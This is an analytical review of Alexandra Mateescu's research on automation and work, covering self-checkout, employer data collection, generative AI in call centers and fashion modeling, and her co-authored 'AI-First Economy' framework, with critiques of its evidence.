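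The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects cashier jobs to fall by another 200,600, or 6.5 percent, by 2035, the largest loss in absolute terms in its *Occupations with the largest job declines*. It names self-service checkout and online shopping as causes but does not say how much each contributes. The pandemic may also have affected employment since 2019. The bureau still expects about 521,300 openings a year, all to replace people who leave.

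The comparison with bank tellers has aged worse. Tellers had worked alongside cash machines for decades, but their number fell by about a third, from 502,700 in 2016 to 339,200 in 2025. In 2016, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected a decline of about 8 percent over ten years. The comparison was also incomplete from the start. Cash machines had helped banks open more branches, but Mateescu and Elish offer no evidence that self-checkout led supermarket chains to open more stores.

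"Reconfigured rather than replaced" is therefore too sharp a contrast, because a job can change for twenty years and then shrink. Mateescu and Elish themselves report that self-checkout made it easier for stores to cut total hours and rely on part-timers. A store that keeps ten cashiers but gives each fewer hours has replaced some labor, though a count of jobs won't show it. Their account of what the remaining work is like doesn't depend on the national totals, so the newer figures don't undermine it.

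The figures also reveal little about AI. In a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel found little sign that job losses were speeding up in occupations that writers on automation often cite as endangered. He treated self-service as an older technology whose effects should be kept separate from those of AI. The bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026) assume that technology will advance at its historical pace, and the bureau warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster. Mateescu's later work on generative AI deals with job loss more directly.

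Amazon's cashierless stores also turned out differently from the forecasts. When the first Amazon Go opened to the public in Seattle in January 2018, using cameras and sensors to charge shoppers as they walked out, commentators predicted the end of the cashier. Mateescu and Elish called it more of an experiment than an established competitor. In January 2026 Amazon said it was closing the Go chain and its Fresh supermarkets, retreating from a costly strategy of running physical grocery stores (Parrish, *Amazon Fresh grocery stores closing, including 2 on LI*, 2026). Mateescu and Elish were right to be cautious, but Amazon gave up both chains together, so the closures may have more to do with the grocery business than with whether the sensors worked.

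### The remark about "killer robots"

Mateescu and Elish end both their summary and their conclusion with the dangers of AI. They expected the harm to come from everyday uses that benefit some people and leave many others behind, and they write that the dangers "have nothing to do with 'killer robots'" or robot overlords.

They took this view in 2019, in response to public discussion that moved between sales talk and science fiction. They meant that a reader who pictures the danger as a robot uprising will overlook the cashier with fewer hours and the small farmer who can't afford a failed experiment. This is sensible advice about where to look, and both cases support it.

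As a statement about all the dangers of AI, it goes far beyond Mateescu and Elish's evidence. They set out to study near-term effects, and they looked at checkout kiosks and crop software, which nobody feared would take over. Finding harm to low-paid workers doesn't rule out other dangers. One could try to argue more strongly, from human infrastructure, that automated systems couldn't turn against people because they all need people to keep them running. Mateescu and Elish don't make that argument, and it would need evidence that the dependence continues as systems become more capable. Interviews about the machines of 2018 can't provide that evidence, and they can't show that advanced AI is dangerous either.

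## Worker data and generative AI: publications from 2023 to 2026

After the home care study, Mateescu wrote less about particular apps and more about the data that nearly all of them collect. *Challenging Worker Datafication* (Mateescu, 2023) reviews what employers do with this data and how workers have fought back. Datafication means turning what workers do, know or look like into data that others can analyze, use or sell. The explainer draws on existing research, court cases and news reports rather than new interviews.

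### What employers collect and what they infer

Employers track workers with GPS, keystroke logs, motion sensors and facial recognition, but they also learn a lot from paper forms that workers fill in. Mateescu is at least as concerned with what employers infer from this data as with how they collect it. Whole Foods scored its stores on the risk of unionization and treated high racial and ethnic diversity as a warning sign. A "union avoidance" firm sorted employees into categories such as "money oriented" and "single mother". When German journalists tested a product that rates job candidates' personalities from video interviews, putting on glasses or a headscarf completely changed the result. Mateescu doubts that better data would fix such a tool, because its designers started from a false idea of what a face can reveal.

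Mateescu has remarked of timekeeping software that old and simple tools can matter more to workers than advanced ones. A time clock, for example, determines which minutes a worker gets paid for. Even without AI, a clock that drops seven minutes a day costs a full-time employee about 29 hours' pay over a 250-day working year. Simple clocks can also collect sensitive data. Illinois courts ruled against a logistics company whose clocks took employees' fingerprints without proper notice and consent.

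### How workers resist data collection or use it themselves

California gives employees of large businesses the right to see, correct and delete their data and to stop employers from selling it. Mateescu thinks such rights are useful but limited, because each worker has to find time to read scattered privacy terms and act on them alone. She cites the AI Now Institute, a research group, which objected that telling workers an algorithm has lowered their wages is no substitute for rules on fair wages. New York and California have gone further by barring warehouse employers from firing people for missing quotas that interfere with bathroom and rest breaks. The legal scholar Veena Dubal wants a ban on collecting data to set a different, opaque pay rate for each gig worker.

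Workers have also gathered their own data. Shipt, a delivery company owned by Target, replaced its pay formula with one that its couriers couldn't understand. The couriers sent screenshots of their pay stubs to a tool built by MIT researchers and the labor group Coworker.org, which used them to work out how the new formula worked. DoorDash couriers relied on an app called Para to see tips that DoorDash hid from them, until DoorDash changed its code in 2021 and cut Para off. Screenshots are harder to block, but someone has to keep collecting them, and knowing the formula doesn't give couriers the power to change it. Mateescu returned to the subject as one of ten co-authors of *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability, Combat Surveillance* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on gig workers who pool their data.

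Stronger privacy doesn't always help workers. Amazon put up posters in its warehouses urging employees to protect their signatures and their privacy from the union. Google fired four employees for breaking data-security rules, and their colleagues said it was retaliation for organizing. One of the more practical remedies Mateescu lists is the Teamsters union's agreement with UPS, which lets the company keep collecting data about drivers but bars it from disciplining them on the basis of data alone. But it takes a strong union to win and enforce such a clause.

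### "Generative AI and Labor"

Generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or code) gave employers a new use for the worker data they had collected. In their December primer *Generative AI and Labor*, Nguyen and Mateescu (2024) argue that these systems depend on human work at every stage and that employers use them to manage people as well as to automate tasks. Nguyen is the lead author.

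An experienced call center agent knows how to calm an angry customer but may not be able to explain how. This is tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and can't easily put into a manual. A model can still learn the phrases she uses from transcripts of her calls, for which she often gets nothing extra. Her employer can then use software to suggest those phrases to other agents during their calls and check whether they follow the suggestions. The employer can also build a chatbot that may eventually replace all the agents.

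Nguyen and Mateescu also update the argument about hidden work from *AI in Context*. Companies hire copywriters to "re-humanize" AI-generated text and pay them less than they used to get for writing the text themselves. In an industry survey, one journalist compared generative AI to self-checkout, because staff now do editing and proofreading that newsrooms used to send to freelancers.

Some employers had reasons besides AI to cut jobs. The National Eating Disorders Association laid off its helpline staff in 2023, shortly after they voted to unionize, and replaced them with a chatbot. The association had to suspend the chatbot, which had given weight-loss advice to people who contacted the helpline. The timing makes it fair to suspect that the layoffs were a response to the vote. The chatbot's failure is weak evidence about what later systems can do, since it involved one product in 2023.

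The primer is weakest on what generative AI can do. Nguyen and Mateescu write that it "merely responds to prompts by summarizing content", which is wrong about the systems of late 2026. Their argument about call center transcripts doesn't depend on this claim. If anything, the more a model can learn from the transcripts, the more they are worth to an employer and the stronger the call center agents' case for being paid.

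### How a fashion model becomes a digital double

For fashion models, the data is their own appearance. In *Fashion's Data Doubles* (2025), Mateescu, the social anthropologist Zoë West and Sanjay Pinto report on interviews with 21 models about how AI was affecting their work. The project was a collaboration between Data & Society, Cornell University's Worker Institute and the Model Alliance, an advocacy group for fashion workers.

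During an ordinary photo shoot or fitting, a model's client takes photographs and sometimes measurements or a 3D body scan. The client can then use AI tools to alter the pictures, show the model in clothes she never wore, or build an avatar of her, without hiring her again. Some digital doubles are public and made with the model's agreement. In March 2025, H&M announced AI replicas of real models and showed Yar Aguer beside her digital "twin", with a line about being in New York and Tokyo on the same day.

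Agencies commonly review and sign contracts on a model's behalf, so she may never see the terms she is consenting to. Some brands collect models' data without any contract language about AI, and others want rights "in perpetuity". It is unclear how much a company can alter a picture before it stops counting as the model's likeness. One interviewee said that the more she spoke up, the less work she got.

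Clients usually pay models per booking, and a client that can reuse one booking many times needs fewer bookings. Interviewees described very low rates for body-scanning jobs, and said agencies may accept those rates to meet short-term targets even if avatars later take away the agencies' business. They thought online catalog work and fit modeling (trying on prototype garments) were most at risk. Most interviewees who had avatars hadn't profited from them. One who had profited got work with major brands through a high-profile agency and an agent who was also a trusted friend, but few newcomers have an agent like hers.

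In a poll of more than 100 models and influencers, described in Model Alliance's *Current Research*, about one in five said someone had asked them to submit to a body scan, which gives a rough idea of how far the practice has spread. According to Model Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence*, 87 percent of respondents to the group's 2023 poll were concerned about AI's negative effects. The group campaigns on the issue, and models who were already worried may have been more likely to answer. The figure on scans is more useful because it concerns what has happened to people rather than what they expect.

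New York's Fashion Workers Act, which the Model Alliance championed, took effect in June 2025. It requires agencies and brands to get a model's clear written consent before creating or using her digital replica. Day Pitney's *AI Replicas Put Fashion Brands at Risk* (2026) describes a pending lawsuit by a New York model who says a company used AI to make new images of her from pictures taken under an expired contract. Written consent should help in cases like hers, but it will do less for a model who signs because she is afraid of losing the job. For that reason, Mateescu and colleagues also want models to have more collective power.

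### The argument of "Last Place in the AI-First Economy"

In *Last Place in the AI-First Economy*, published in spring 2026, Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto try to explain why employers in very different industries are adopting AI and why workers have so little say in it. In mid-2025 they held 15 interviews with 21 experts, including labor leaders, policy specialists and researchers, whose expertise ranged from warehousing to higher education. They asked about the experts' main concerns, what was driving adoption and what was still unknown. They also reviewed research and news reports, and presented a draft framework to a working group in October 2025.

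One of the framework's four parts is "weaponized efficiency," the use of efficiency claims to justify changes that workers can't contest because they don't control how efficiency is measured. For example, health insurers use generative AI to deny claims faster, and hospitals use it to write appeals. Each side may process more documents per hour, but patients don't necessarily get more care.

"Institutional capture" happens when underfunded public services come to depend on AI companies. In 2025 Congress added work-reporting requirements to Medicaid, so state employees have to process millions of verifications, and states are now trying to use AI to handle the work. Mateescu and colleagues argue that lawmakers often create the problem that AI is then supposed to solve. Congress did something similar with electronic visit verification, when it added a check on people who use Medicaid and left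 states to buy the software.

"Occupational erosion" is their term for companies redefining a skilled job as something a less skilled person can do with AI. *The Washington Post* said it would hire more "nonprofessional writers", with an AI editor to coach them, and a few months later it laid off many of its professional staff. This doesn't prove that the AI editor caused the layoffs, since newspapers were cutting staff long before they had AI editors.

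"Racial and structural inequality" concerns which workers AI harms. Film and television studios are using AI for some of the work of writers' assistants and other junior staff. Women and people of color have made many of their recent gains in entry-level jobs, so losing these jobs could also make senior staff less diverse years later.

Mateescu and colleagues describe these four developments as a vicious cycle. Claims about efficiency make AI look like the natural remedy for an understaffed school or hospital. Once the institution relies on a vendor's system, the vendor gains influence over what counts as expertise there. Employers can then treat the staff as less skilled and pay them less, which hurts most in jobs that already have low status. Low status also makes the next claim about efficiency easier to believe, because people who already consider teachers or clerks inefficient are readier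 to think a machine could do their jobs.

The proposed cycle is plausible, and it improves on studies that consider one tool at a time. But the examples for its steps come from insurers, Medicaid offices, a newspaper and Hollywood, and no single institution is followed through the whole cycle. A study of one hospital system over several years, covering its budget, contracts, job descriptions and pay by race and gender, could show whether one step leads to the next. Mateescu and colleagues present the framework as the starting point for new research, and in *Beyond the Hype*, Data & Society announced a cross-industry project for 2026.

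### "Good" and "bad" workplace technology

Mateescu thinks policymakers are too quick to divide workplace technology into good tools that help workers and bad ones that monitor them. "An algorithmic assistant can very easily also be your algorithmic boss," she told the Siegel Family Endowment. For example, software that suggests phrases to a call center agent may help her with a difficult customer while recording whether she follows its advice. In 2024 Nguyen and Mateescu had raised the same concern about a chatbot that Uber planned for its drivers. The chatbot was meant only to answer questions about electric vehicles, but Uber already used drivers' personal data to influence their behavior and calculate their pay.

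Mateescu is right that a product's label is little help in deciding how to regulate it. Regulators still have to set limits, but they can set them on uses instead of products. A rule could allow the call center software to offer suggestions but forbid managers from using its records in evaluations, much as the UPS contract limits what the company may do with drivers' data.

Mateescu and colleagues make broad requests of policymakers, calling for democratic oversight of AI and a "worker-first agenda". They criticize policies that only retrain individuals or consult them about design without any assurance that they will benefit. They point to union contracts and professional standards as ways to achieve their goals. In one case, an arbitrator found that *Politico*'s management had broken the AI terms of its newsroom's contract because its AI tools didn't meet journalistic standards. The earlier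 2024 primer would be more useful to a legislator drafting a bill because its ideas are more specific, including a ban on perpetual rights to a worker's likeness and a right to "retire" one's synthetic voice or image.

### Efficiency gains, jobs and who benefits

The experts Mateescu and colleagues interviewed were well placed to notice problems that recur across industries. Many of them represent or advise workers, and staff of unions and worker advocacy groups commented on the draft. People in these roles hear more from employees hurt by a new system than from those who find it useful. The researchers didn't measure productivity themselves.

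Some critics ask how to share AI's efficiency gains with workers, and Mateescu and colleagues reply that the gains "remain to be proven" and may vary widely. Some evidence supported this view in early 2026. One study had found that AI coding tools made some experienced programmers less productive, and in surveys reported by *The Wall Street Journal*, most employees below management level said that AI saved them little or no time.

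Both findings concern tools in use by early 2026, so they can't show how much labor later systems save. A claim that gains are unproven needs new evidence each time the tools improve.

How much an employer saves by using a system also depends on how much work it takes to check the results, not only on what the system can do. Suppose an AI agent completes half of 100 freelance projects acceptably. Someone still has to find out which 50 they are. If checking is quick, as with code that can be run against tests, the savings could be large. They will be smaller if the reviewer has to redo much of the work to judge it.

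A firm that saves labor may cut staff, but it may instead produce more or take on new kinds of work. Mateescu and colleagues argue that Salesforce, Amazon and Walmart used AI as an excuse to lay off tens of thousands of people. If they are right, jobs can disappear even where the software saves little labor, so layoff counts don't measure how well it works. They are also wary of forecasts. Democrats on a Senate committee warned that AI could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs, a figure they got by asking ChatGPT.

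Even a proven productivity gain may not reach the worker. Suppose a freelance translator charges $200 for a job that takes ten hours, or $20 an hour. AI cuts the job to five hours, but her competitors have the same software and the price falls to $100, so her clients get the entire gain. She does twice as much work per hour but still earns $20 an hour, and she now needs twice as many jobs to make the same weekly income. Mateescu and colleagues mainly address who benefits from such gains, and they can do that without showing that AI is inefficient.

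However, AI's capabilities do affect how well their remedies can work. Unions can bargain over AI because employers need their members' work, and they lose leverage if software can do more of that work. Mateescu and colleagues cite a Brookings Institution report that found a "stark mismatch" between the occupations most exposed to generative AI and those where workers have unions or similar support. If AI improves quickly, workers in the exposed occupations may have little time to organize.

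### Comments on AI personhood and regulation

In an October 2025 comment to *HuffPost*, Mateescu objected to what she considers the commercial and legal motives behind the idea of AI personhood. The comment, which Data & Society quotes in its list of press coverage, ends with the words "that I don't think we should buy into". Her objection doesn't settle whether an AI system could ever deserve moral or legal standing, because a company can have a selfish reason to promote a true claim.

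On regulation, she told the Siegel Family Endowment in 2026 that many of the technology's harms are already known, but "political will and collective worker power" are missing. She spoke favorably of efforts to prohibit algorithmic management that leads employers to break labor law. In the 2026 primer, she and her co-authors criticize the federal government for blocking state rules on AI and leaving companies to regulate themselves. They also warn that AI could weaken democratic institutions, including those that enforce labor rights. The primer doesn't discuss human extinction or loss of control over AI systems.
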